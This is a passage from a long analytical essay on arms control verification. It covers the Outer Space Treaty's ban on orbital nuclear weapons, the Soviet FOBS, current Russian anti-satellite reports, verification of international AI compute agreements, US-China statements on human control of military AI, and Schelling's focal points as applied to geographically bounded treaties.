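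If the watching state can learn enough by its own means to check compliance, it needs no inspectors, and the two states can make a "closed deal". Otherwise the other state has to open up, and the more it opens, the better the watching state would do in a war. Past some point, the watching state would gain more by using what it had learned than by keeping the deal. The other state can foresee this and refuses to open that far. This limit is the security requirement. An "open deal", one with inspectors or other cooperation, is possible only if the openness needed to check compliance does not exceed that limit.

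### An illustrative example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a deal would save the two states 10 units between them. Arming costs 2 units and has a one-in-five chance of success in each round. Success would leave the cheat 40 units better off than being caught. For simplicity, δ is 1. The expected gain from cheating is then −2 + 0.2 × 40, or 6 units. The expected loss is (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 10, where τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt. The loss reaches 6 units when τ is 0.5, so the watching state needs at least a 50 percent chance of detection.

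The monitored state could also expel the monitors and arm openly. That gamble is worth the same 6 units, so the state must receive at least 6 of the 10 units the deal saves. This leaves at most 4 for the monitoring state. If the secrets it learned were worth more than 4 units in a war, it would do better to use them.

Suppose that satellites alone give a 30 percent chance of detection, and that each further 10 percentage points require access that gives away secrets worth 1 unit. The monitored state can safely allow up to 70 percent, so a deal is possible between the minimum of 50 percent and 70 percent. (In the full model, the lost secrets also raise the minimum somewhat, which this version ignores.) If the banned weapons stand next to more sensitive ones, and each further 10 points give away secrets worth 4 units, the maximum falls to 40 percent, which is below the minimum, so no deal is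 possible.

The deal would hold if better satellites raised the unaided chance of detection to 50 percent. A weapon that took longer to build would also help. If an attempt had only a one-in-ten chance of success per round, the minimum chance of detection needed would fall to about 11 percent, which the existing satellites could meet.

### How well the model fits history

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their battleships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces, because they could quickly turn civilian aircraft and conscripts to military use. Britain refused the inspections that might have solved this problem. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have shown France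 how little a British promise of help was worth.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the sites of the service that guarded him. It may have done so to protect him, since the United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

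The Soviet Union had similar fears. In an appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman cite a 1963 paper for the US arms control agency which concluded that Moscow mainly feared inspectors would find targets for an American first strike. But in 1959 Moscow had accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had few secrets to lose, so it did not object to inspectors on principle.

Coe and Vaynman's comparison of two missile negotiations is less convincing. In 1964 the United States proposed a missile freeze with inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries signed SALT I without inspections in 1972, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to the reconnaissance satellites that had arrived in between. But they also note that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, which might have been reason enough to refuse.

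The model also assumes that both sides would be better off with a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* objects that two rivals must be open to a bargain before verification is worth discussing. Vaynman has since given more weight to politics. Her 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary.

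### Whether permitted and forbidden uses look alike

Some technologies are harder to monitor because they have both military and civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces the difficulty to two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. If the two uses look alike, a state needs closer monitoring to catch a violation. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology. If they use it everywhere, an inspector checking one thing will see many others.

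| | Few uses | Used widely |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to a deal: satellites before 1970, long-range missiles after 1970 | Inspections give away a lot, but states can often do without them: warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | States need close inspections but can usually tolerate them: plants that make nuclear fuel | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology, satellites since 1970 |

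Vaynman and Volpe applied this scheme to 24 military technologies. In the dead zone they found only one arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. They scored the technologies themselves, using historical case studies, so a sceptic could classify some of them differently.

Vaynman and Volpe's account of the missile talks differs from Coe and Vaynman's. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for space flights and nuclear missiles, so American satellite images could show a rocket but not its purpose. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos and space rockets had grown much larger. Vaynman and Volpe think this change mattered more than better cameras did. In both accounts, each side could check the limits from outside by 1972.

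### How the parties could watch each accord

In 1949, American aircraft carrying filter papers collected debris from the first Soviet bomb within days of the test, thousands of kilometres from the site. Explosions in space leave no such debris to collect, so in October 1963, the month the test ban took effect, the United States launched its first pair of Vela satellites to look for radiation from such explosions. Time's *The Atomic Arsenal* also mentions instruments that detect the glow when X-rays from an explosion in space strike nitrogen high in the atmosphere.

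Defense Secretary McNamara also argued that the Soviet Union had little to gain from breaking the ban. According to Time, he said even a carefully planned series of tests could not give it a significant or permanent lead. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, he thought *G* was small, and a smaller *G* means a deal can work with a lower chance of detecting violations.

Detecting a test does not always show who carried it out. In September 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion, over the far southern ocean. American experts disagreed over whether it was a bomb, and the US government has never officially attributed it to any country.

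The weapons clause of the Outer Space Treaty was harder to check. Radar and telescopes can show a satellite's path and rough size, but they cannot show what is inside. The treaty provides no inspections in orbit, and Vaynman and Volpe report that American officials nevertheless relied on their own intelligence. A 1966 American report on Soviet "bombs in orbit" said that "it would be extremely difficult to conceal such a program." A programme involves factories, test flights and many launches, so it would be much harder to hide than a single warhead on an ordinary-looking satellite.

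The American military was less confident. *The Orbital Bombing System*, a 1967 document in the CIA's files, quotes General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, telling the Senate's hearings on the treaty that more work was needed on ways to "detect and verify" nuclear weapons in orbit. The United States was about to ratify a ban that its senior officer thought it could not yet fully check. It could accept that risk because a few hidden warheads would have added little to the thousands that both sides could already deliver by missile and bomber.

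According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), methods of checking compliance in space have still not kept pace with the world's dependence on satellites. In 2024, US national security adviser Jake Sullivan said that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. If Russia put such a weapon into orbit, tracking its path would not reveal the warhead.

Checking compliance with the Incidents at Sea Agreement took no special equipment, because a crew can see when another vessel nearly rams its ship. The two sides may still disagree about who caused an incident, but neither has to reveal anything that isn't already visible at sea. The only thing to verify about the hotline was whether it worked. Governments can't tell from a working line whether a message is true, and the same would apply to a channel for governments to warn each other of AI accidents.

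All four accords fit the idea of a closed deal, but we can't use them to test the theory, since governments may have chosen these subjects because they were easy to check.

### What a rival can see of AI

Satellites can photograph a large data centre, its cooling equipment and its power supply, but they cannot show what the chips inside are calculating. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that it would be difficult to distinguish one kind of work from another by power use if a government were trying to disguise it. Temporary access to the code might make this feasible, but monitors would need the other side's cooperation to get it.

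Scher and Thiergart also advise against relying on searches for secret data centres, because a government could split a training run among several smaller buildings. They prefer to track chips from the factory, since only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none leave, or new chips could be designed to report their location.

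The owner would then have to account for how it used its chips. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Suppose an agreement bans any training run that takes 5 million chip-hours or more. If the owner can prove that 6 million went to permitted work, the remaining 1.2 million are too few for a banned run. But after five such months, 6 million chip-hours would be unexplained, which is enough for one. To test the owner's records, monitors could repeat part of the declared work in a data centre that both countries trust, but Scher and Thiergart call building one "a tall order".

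Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone because military and civilian systems will probably look the same from outside, and inspecting their code to tell them apart could also reveal secrets about other weapons and products. They suggest that states regulate behaviour, whose effects others can observe, rather than possession. They acknowledge that a state could then respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a collision at sea, but it is a poor way to prevent a pandemic.

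Their judgment is about AI systems in general, but training compute is easier to observe. Daley places training compute between missiles in fixed silos, which are easier to monitor, and biotechnology, which is harder because the same tank may brew beer or grow a biological weapon.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better technology can make an agreement harder to reach, even though it would seem to make any agreement easier to check. Software that finds a forbidden training run in a stream of data can find other things in the same data. A rival might combine regular reports on chip use with satellite pictures and data on hiring and power consumption to work out when a laboratory runs its experiments. It could also keep the data and analyse them again years later with better AI.

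A cautious government would respond by handing over less. Its rival would then be less sure that the government was complying, and opponents of the agreement could use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks would require more access, which would make the monitored government more worried about spying.

In the illustrative example, a tool that raised the chance of detecting violations from outside to 50 percent would make inspectors unnecessary, but one that extracted four times as many secrets from the same access would make a deal impossible. AI could improve both abilities, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

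Another difficulty is that adequate verification has to detect violations early enough to leave time to respond. Daley points out that discovering a banned training run after someone has trained and copied the model is too late.

### The optimists' reply

Optimists answer that monitors can learn whether a country is complying without learning much else. The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles is a good precedent. A Soviet factory made a permitted missile whose first stage was identical to that of a banned one. The Americans wanted inspections anywhere at any time until they realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States. Their experts then developed a kind of X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage without anyone opening the container. Even so, Coe and Vaynman report that the Soviets later accused the Americans of taking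 images several centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose something similar for computing. Monitors would have to confirm that a country's declared work was what it claimed, and that it had no undeclared work going on elsewhere. Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways to do this:

- security features inside the chips, which record what they do;
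- devices that read the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary intelligence work.

A cheat would have to defeat all six methods, and the technical ones would analyse sensitive data without showing it to the other side. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, and think governments could eventually have confidence in such a system. But they say that the first three methods could probably be circumvented today, and that many of the necessary devices do not exist. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, though they would work only if people who knew of a violation reported it or could not lie convincingly when interviewed.

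As a quicker route, Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often replace missing technology, given enough political will. Khrushchev refused an open deal of this kind in 1963. Baker and colleagues list six methods and describe only one, intelligence work, as possibly feasible without the other side's help.

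## Banning what neither side planned to deploy: the Outer Space Treaty's weapons clause

A preventive ban forbids a weapon, or a way of using one, before anyone has deployed it. Disarmament requires states to give up weapons they already own, as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did. The 1963 test ban falls somewhere between, because it stopped something the parties were already doing. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty is preventive, because in 1967 neither superpower had a nuclear weapon in orbit to take down. It also set the limit at zero for everyone, so the parties did not have to argue about how many each could keep.

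### From overseas bases to a UN resolution

In the late 1950s the United States and its allies proposed to keep weapons out of space, with international inspection. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Outer Space Treaty* likens the plan to the Antarctic Treaty and says the Soviet Union opposed the idea partly because Moscow had begun testing its first intercontinental missile. Such missiles pass through space on the way to their targets, and the Soviet Union needed them more than the United States did, because American bombers and shorter-range missiles could reach it from bases in Europe and Asia. Moscow answered that it would restrict military uses of space only if the Americans gave up those bases.

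Few senior American officials wanted bombs in orbit. *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono 2025), a history of American space diplomacy, quotes a 1955 National Security Council report that concluded a satellite would "always be a poor choice" for attacking targets on Earth. In 1958 the deputy secretary of defense, Donald Quarles, forbade the Air Force to consider such use in its plans. Two Air Force generals, Curtis LeMay and Donald Putt, objected that the Soviet Union might go ahead, and the Air Force still made preliminary studies. In 1962 the CIA judged that orbital weapons would remain inferior to ordinary missiles until the end of the decade because they would be less accurate, slower to use and easier to attack.

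That spring Canada's foreign minister proposed a separate ban on nuclear weapons in space, without consulting Washington. A committee of American officials recommended "firm opposition" because the proposal included no inspections. Kennedy asked whether the committee had considered a ban that each side would check by its own means. Raymond Garthoff, the committee's executive secretary, who later wrote an account of the episode, replied that it had not fully examined a purely declaratory ban. Kennedy ordered it to do so and asked whether the United States had to insist on inspections in every area of disarmament, including those where a simple declaration would serve it well.

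On 5 September 1962, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric announced that the United States had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. He called the idea "just not a rational military strategy" for the foreseeable future and argued that nothing would encourage a Soviet programme more than an American one. He also warned that the United States would respond if the Soviet Union went first.

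The Joint Chiefs of Staff disliked the idea of a ban. They thought that orbital weapons might soon compete with missiles on land and in submarines, that an agreement without inspections would set a bad precedent, and that the Soviet Union could develop a weapon in secret while the United States developed none. The CIA worried that Moscow would demand a ban on spy satellites as well. Kennedy nevertheless chose the declaratory ban on 2 October. American officials put it to Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, on 17 October, after the Cuban missile crisis had begun, and he again asked for the removal of the overseas bases.

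A year later to the day, the UN General Assembly adopted the ban without a vote. Gromyko had told the Assembly in September 1963 that his government was ready to agree "here and now", and no longer mentioned the bases as a condition. Buono attributes the change partly to the scare of the Cuban missile crisis and partly to satellites. The Soviet Union had begun to benefit from its own spy satellites and stopped demanding an end to American ones. The ban also helped Washington defend its satellites in public by separating aggressive uses of space from merely military ones. *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* adds that the Kennedy administration wanted to avoid the political trouble that Soviet bombs permanently overhead would cause.

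The UN General Assembly's *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963), Resolution 1884, welcomes statements by the United States and the Soviet Union that they do not intend to station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in space, and calls on all states to refrain from doing so. The resolution was a political commitment, but the Outer Space Treaty repeated its wording in binding form little more than three years later. The treaty opened for signature in January 1967, received the US Senate's unanimous consent in April, and entered into force on 10 October.

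### What Article IV forbids

Article IV prohibits parties from placing objects carrying nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth. It also prohibits them from installing such weapons on celestial bodies, meaning the Moon, planets and asteroids, or stationing them "in outer space in any other manner", which would cover, for example, a bomb circling the Sun.

All three concern weapons that stay in space. A ballistic missile only passes through, and the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* confirms that the treaty does not prohibit such missiles, whatever warheads they carry. Without that exemption, the superpowers would have had to scrap the missiles on which both relied.

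The word "carrying" narrows the ban further. A state may build a satellite designed to hold a nuclear bomb, store the satellite, and launch it empty. The state breaks Article IV only when it launches the satellite with the bomb aboard.

The treaty doesn't define weapons of mass destruction. Governments usually take the phrase to mean nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so the treaty permits lasers and ordinary explosives in orbit. The missing definition might matter if someone invented a new kind of weapon that could kill on the same scale, but it doesn't affect nuclear weapons, because Article IV names them.

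The rule for the Moon and other celestial bodies is much stricter. States may use them only for peaceful purposes, and may not build military bases, test weapons of any kind or hold military manoeuvres there. According to the Arms Control Association, some analysts read the treaty's repeated references to peaceful purposes as a ban on all weapons anywhere in space. That reading is hard to reconcile with Article IV, which bans all weapons tests on celestial bodies but not in orbit, where it prohibits only one class of weapon.

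### The bomb that would leave orbit early

Less than four weeks after the treaty entered into force, the United States had to decide what "place in orbit" meant. On 3 November 1967, Defense Secretary McNamara announced that the Soviet Union was probably testing a *fractional orbital bombardment system*, or FOBS (*News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, 1967). A rocket would put a warhead into a very low orbit, and a second engine would slow it so that it fell on its target, generally before it completed one orbit.

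An ordinary intercontinental missile rises to about 800 miles (1,300 kilometres), while the FOBS warhead would fly at about 100 miles (160 kilometres). Because the Earth is round, a ground radar can detect an object at the higher altitude from about 3,800 kilometres away, but one at the lower altitude from only about 1,400. At orbital speed, nearly 8 kilometres a second, the warhead would cover 1,400 kilometres in about three minutes. It could also approach from the south, which the main American warning radars did not cover.

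McNamara thought the Soviet planners were targeting American bombers, which needed warning time to take off. To gain surprise, they would have to accept a smaller warhead and much worse accuracy. He was not alarmed, because the United States was introducing a new type of radar that could see beyond the horizon and restore the lost warning time.

When asked about the treaty, he replied that the Soviets had promised not to put warheads in "full orbit", and that a FOBS flew only a fraction of one. The White House filed the transcript with memos from officials who disagreed with his reasoning. Edward Welsh, who ran the government's space council, pointed out the next day that Article IV does not contain the phrase "full orbit". In his view, a spacecraft is in orbit as soon as it is high and fast enough to circle the Earth, even if it is brought down sooner. By this reading, a FOBS with a nuclear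 warhead would break the treaty as soon as it reached orbit.

Spurgeon Keeny, a White House official, agreed with Welsh about the physics but not the law. He argued that the drafters had meant to stop states from keeping bombs overhead in peacetime as a threat, whereas a FOBS would fly only in a war, much like a missile. But he considered the argument about orbits secondary. His main reason for concluding that the Soviet Union had not broken the treaty was that nobody had evidence that the tests carried nuclear warheads, and Article IV does not restrict testing without them.

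Keeny also saw a risk in McNamara's distinction. The Soviet vehicle clearly could circle the Earth several times if its controllers let it. If the United States insisted that only a full orbit counted, it might have to call such a flight a violation without knowing whether the vehicle carried a bomb. Keeny advised colleagues to play the distinction down. Two days later the State Department ignored this advice and asserted in a cable to every American embassy that even a test with a live warhead would be legal if the warhead did not complete an orbit.

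The lenient reading was convenient for Washington. In a draft statement in the same file, prepared for possible use in the Senate, Keeny warned that loose accusations would degrade the treaty and argued that the weapon mattered little. SALT II, which the two governments signed in 1979 but never brought into force, would have closed the gap by expressly banning fractional orbital missiles, including their development and testing. The Soviet Union gave up the system in the early 1980s without ever having put a warhead in orbit.

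### Whether a cheap ban is worth having

Banning a weapon that nobody wants changes very little. Many American officials used this argument to support the 1963 resolution, since it meant that the country would lose nothing by agreeing. A critic can use the same argument to say that Article IV has little depth.

However, the matter was less settled than "nobody wanted it" suggests. LeMay and Putt wanted at least to study orbital bombs, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option. The Soviet Union had started the first of three FOBS projects in March 1961, more than two years before Gromyko's offer. Each government also had to guess what the other was doing, and a state may build a weapon it dislikes because it expects its rival to build one.

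A simple inequality shows how a ban could help. Let *b* be what the weapon is worth to a state whose rival has none, *r* the extra value once the rival has it, *p* the chance that the rival will deploy it, and *c* the cost. If the state has publicly promised not to deploy the weapon, breaking the promise also has a political cost, *v*. It deploys if

$$b + pr > c + v$$

With invented values of 0 for *b*, 5 for *r* and 3 for *c*, a state that has made no promise deploys if it thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely to do so. If breaking a promise carries a penalty of 1 unit, that threshold rises to 80 percent. The rival's own promise may also lower *p*. The ban can therefore matter even when neither side sees any use for the weapon in itself, because it makes each less likely to deploy out of fear that the other will.

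Supporters of preventive bans add that the promise remains in place if the weapon later becomes attractive. In the example, suppose a new use raises *b* to 2 units. The state would then deploy if it saw a more than 40 percent chance that its rival will, compared with 20 percent without the promise. But if *b* rises above 4, it deploys whatever its rival does. A promise that was easy to make can prevent deployment when the temptation is mild, but there is no reason to expect it to do so when the temptation is strong.

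The economist Thomas Schelling, a leading theorist of arms control, had another objection, calling the outcry against orbital bombs "intellectual laziness". He argued that the bombs might make a surprise attack less likely, because an attacker could not count on destroying them all. He compared the campaign for a ban to someone who gives up smoking for his health, treats it as a test of resolve, and sticks to it after learning that smoking is good for him. If Schelling was right, the ban had a drawback that its supporters had overlooked. But orbital bombs were also likely to provoke counter-weapons, and Buono quotes the arms control agency's warning about a "grim game" of measure and countermeasure in space.

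The Soviet fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) is only weak evidence that the weapons clause restrained anyone. The Soviet Union did comply with the clause as Washington interpreted it, but it had little reason to violate it, because a bomb left in orbit would have given the Americans more warning and a chance to shoot it down.

### A nuclear weapon against satellites

Russia may now have a stronger reason to break the ban than the Soviet Union ever did. In the 1960s, the main objections to orbital bombs were that they were inaccurate and inefficient for attacking targets on the ground. An orbital bomb meant to destroy satellites doesn't need to be accurate. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion in belts around the planet, and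 the radiation damaged satellites far from the blast.

Few satellites were in orbit to be damaged then, but today there are thousands, and armies depend on them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) describes attacks on American satellites as part of both Soviet and Russian planning for nuclear war, intended to keep Russia's deterrent credible.

After American officials accused Russia in 2024 of developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, the United States and Japan put a resolution to the UN Security Council. It would have reaffirmed Article IV and called on states not to *develop* nuclear weapons for use in orbit, which Article IV does not forbid. On 24 April 2024 thirteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia argued that the Council should call for a ban on all weapons in space. An amendment it had proposed with China to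 add that call had failed to get enough votes.

The accusations have since become more specific. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's latest report on space threats, with information up to July 2026, concludes that Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. UA.News' *US intelligence says Russia is developing nuclear weapons satellite* summarises the agency's warning that such a weapon could suddenly disable thousands of satellites, including those used for navigation and communications. In November, German journalists reported that Western intelligence services expected a possible launch before the end of the year. According to Diario de Pernambuco's *Imprensa alemã acusa Rússia de planejar colocar armas nucleares no espaço* (2026), they named the satellite as Sputnik-S and wrote that Russia had kept it near Moscow for years and could launch it within 60 days. The Kremlin's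 spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, denied the reports. IBTimes UK's *Russia's Reported Nuclear Space Weapon Could Disrupt GPS and Electricity for Millions* (2026), published at the end of November, notes that the reports do not establish that Russia has deployed anything.

Even if the reports are accurate, Russia has not broken Article IV, which, as Washington read it in 1967, allows a state to develop such a satellite and keep it in a warehouse. Launching it would violate the treaty, but other governments might be unable to prove it because they cannot see what is inside. Keeny worried about this problem. The argument over fractional orbits would not apply to a bomb in a satellite that stays up for months, however, so governments that agreed the bomb was there would also agree that it was illegal.

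Article IV also restricts only where the weapon is kept. In the 1960s the United States kept nuclear-armed rockets on a Pacific island for destroying satellites, without breaking any commitment. Russia could do the same today, although testing the weapon in space would violate the 1963 test ban treaty.

Russia has denied the accusation and stayed in the treaty, though it could leave on a year's notice. This suggests that it still sees some disadvantage in openly breaking the ban, or at least prefers to keep others unsure. It may also have no plan to launch such a weapon. If it does launch one, the ban will have failed in the case its supporters most wanted it for, though after nearly sixty years in which no state is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit.

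### Human control over nuclear and military decisions

The United States and China have made one promise about AI that resembles the 1963 resolution. In Lima on 16 November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their official summaries. The commitment was political, and neither government was known to be planning to give up human control. The United States had already made human control its policy in 2022, and China had never announced any intention to let a computer launch its missiles.

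Trump and Xi may have gone further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but the two governments describe the meeting differently. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American version in a television interview the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". In the Chinese version, from the state news agency Xinhua as relayed by the state newspaper Global Times (2026), Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate so that AI "always remains under human control". He did not single out military decisions, and the account presents this as his proposal and mentions no agreement.

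VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI) adds that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Trump, Xi and Putin signed a joint declaration in Shenzhen that day promising a dialogue on nuclear risks, but it does not mention AI, according to Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026), which printed the text. Trump afterwards spoke more generally of "joint guardrails" and of "moderate regulations for safety purposes" that he said both leaders wanted.

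Even Bessent's own phrases differ in meaning. If a general ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then picked its targets on its own, that would satisfy his later formula, that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved", but it would break the rule that humans take part in any military decision. Nobody has said which version applies or what makes an action "major". The drafters of Article IV also left a term undefined, but they named nuclear weapons, the case they cared about most.

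The two AI promises also differ in how much each side would have to give up. Neither side would give up much by keeping a human in charge of nuclear launch, as far as outsiders can tell, but both armed forces want military AI in general. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports that the Pentagon announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army hopes to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. He fears that without clear limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

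A promise of human control is also harder to check than a ban on orbital bombs, where a rival can at least watch the launches. A rival would need access to the command system to learn whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a computer's recommendation, and any government would be very reluctant to open that system to inspection.

In 1963, two public statements of intent became a UN resolution within weeks and a treaty within four years. The Shenzhen understanding has not reached even the first of those stages, because only one government has described it as an agreement. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A joint text there would at least show which of Bessent's versions Beijing accepts.

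## Physical places as the limits of an agreement

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bars its parties from keeping certain weapons in listed places but does not limit how many they may own. Several other accords of the period also apply only to particular places. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military bases and weapons tests in Antarctica. The 1963 test ban covers tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, the Incidents at Sea Agreement applies on the high seas, and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans nuclear weapons from most of the ocean floor. Others, including the hotline agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, are not tied to particular places.

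One reason arms control agreements were limited to physical places is that some of those places were still free of nuclear weapons. Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)* quotes President Nixon's hope that a seabed agreement would, like the Antarctic and space treaties, "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start." But that doesn't explain the agreements covering the atmosphere, where the superpowers had exploded hundreds of bombs, or the high seas, which were full of warships. Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining suggests a more general reason.

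### Schelling's focal points

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, describes games that he gave people to play without talking to each other. In one, two rival commanders each mark on a map the line that their troops will occupy. The troops fight if the lines overlap or leave a gap, so the commanders avoid a battle only by choosing the same line.

The map had one river, and 14 of the 22 people who played one commander drew their line along it, as did 14 of those who played the other. The remaining 15 players drew 14 different lines, so only one of the 56 possible pairings among them matched. The river worked because it was the only one on the map and each player could expect the other to notice it, even though it did not divide the land fairly. Players could not coordinate on a road in the same way because the map had several. Schelling calls such an outcome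 a *focal point*, meaning one that people settle on because each expects the other to expect it.

He thinks focal points also matter, though less strongly, when the rivals can talk. A negotiator who makes concessions needs a stopping point that the other side will find believable. If he has demanded 60 percent and retreats to 50, he can hold firm there. If he retreats to 49, his opponent will assume that he is still retreating.

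In the Second World War the armies kept to "no gas", although a rule allowing some gas in some circumstances might have been fairer. In extracts from his later book *Arms and Influence*, posted on the blog Isegoria as *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), Schelling applies the same argument to nuclear weapons in Korea: "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?" He concluded that such limits have to be "qualitative and discrete, rather than quantitative and continuous." Everyone can see a difference in kind, such as that between land and water, but when a limit is a point on a scale, somebody can always propose the next point along.

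Many lines on a map mark a difference in kind. Others are arbitrary but already known to everybody, such as the 38th parallel in Korea. The Antarctic Treaty uses one of these arbitrary lines. According to its text in the United Nations Treaty Series, it applies south of 60 degrees South, a latitude that crosses open ocean.

Schelling's players were a small, informal sample, and his theory fits wars better than treaties. He acknowledged that negotiators with enough time and lawyers could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union did agree on a numerical limit, in a treaty that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. They then argued for years about whether Soviet tests had exceeded it, because seismologists could only estimate the size of an explosion. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990. The 1963 ban forbade explosions of any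 size in the air, so nobody had to measure them.

### What a place does in a treaty

Limiting an agreement to a physical place helps to define the forbidden act, keeps the obligation from extending into a country's domestic affairs, and makes a breach recognisable, though it does each of these imperfectly.

The test ban used places to simplify its definition. It prohibited every nuclear explosion in three environments, so the parties did not need to say which explosions counted as weapons tests. The treaty also forbids underground explosions whose debris crosses a border, and this rule was harder to apply. In January 1965, a Soviet explosion that dug a reservoir in Kazakhstan released radioactive material that reached Japan. The United States asked the Soviet Union for an explanation but did not treat the release as a reason to leave the treaty. In practice, the ban on any debris crossing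 a border had become a judgment about how much debris was too much.

Confining a duty to certain places also limited how far it reached into a country's domestic affairs. Orbit, the high seas and the deep seabed belong to no country, so a rule about them need not restrict factories or laboratories. Antarctica was harder because seven countries claimed parts of it, so the treaty froze the dispute. *Peaceful Purposes Only*, a New Zealand newspaper's summary from December 1959, reports that no state could make a new claim or enlarge an old one while the treaty was in force. The test ban did apply within national territory, including the air above Nevada, but it restricted only one kind of act there, which other countries could detect from outside.

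The seabed was harder to negotiate because it begins at every country's coast. In March 1969 the Soviet Union proposed to ban all military use of the seabed beyond 12 miles from shore. The United States wanted to ban only weapons of mass destruction, but beyond three miles. According to the Arms Control Association, the Americans refused complete demilitarisation because their defence depended on submarine systems and other technologies. In August the Soviet Union offered a ban on nuclear weapons instead. Gerard Smith, who ran the US arms control agency, called this "a substantial move in our direction" in *Talking Points Prepared for Secretary of State Rogers* (Smith, 1969) and noted that Moscow had given up a propaganda advantage. The final treaty bans weapons of mass destruction, as the United States wanted, beyond the 12 miles the Soviet Union had proposed.

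The twelve-mile limit in the *Seabed Treaty* (1971) is a matter of degree, but the negotiators took it from a 1958 convention, which had used it to bound the zone where a coastal state could enforce its customs laws. Schelling had observed that a precedent often settles a bargain even when it has little logical connection with the matter in dispute.

The treaty's coastal zone thoroughly protects domestic affairs by letting a coastal state put nuclear weapons on the seabed within 12 miles of its shore. Other states may not do so, except under the coastal state's territorial waters, where the ban applies to nobody. For example, a country that claimed three miles of territorial waters could let an ally place weapons there, but only the country itself could place them between three and 12 miles out. The exemption covers the part of the seabed that a country could most easily build on and guard.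 It probably made little difference, since both superpowers already had missiles on land and in submarines, which the treaty did not restrict. Time's *Hands Beneath the Sea* ranked the proposal well below the 1963 test ban.

Recognising a breach depends on knowing where the place covered by an agreement ends. In 1972 governments disagreed about the width of territorial waters. The United States recognised three miles, and the Soviet Union claimed 12. The Incidents at Sea Agreement covers the high seas without defining where they begin, so the United States would have considered a near-collision seven miles off the Soviet coast to be on the high seas, while the Soviet Union would have considered it to be in Soviet waters. The Seabed Treaty avoids this problem by fixing its own distance and stating, in Article IV, that nothing in it supports or weakens any claim to the sea. That may not have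 reassured El Salvador, Peru and Ecuador, which all claimed 200 miles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seabed Arms Control Treaty* gives the UN vote on the final draft as 104 to 2, with El Salvador and Peru against and Ecuador and France abstaining.

Article III of the Seabed Treaty lets each party observe what the others do on the ocean floor, as long as it doesn't interfere. If a party finds an installation whose owner it can't identify, it must first ask the states in the region, and may inspect the installation if the owner is still unknown. Finding something with no identifiable owner would have been unusual on the seabed, but it is common in computer networks.

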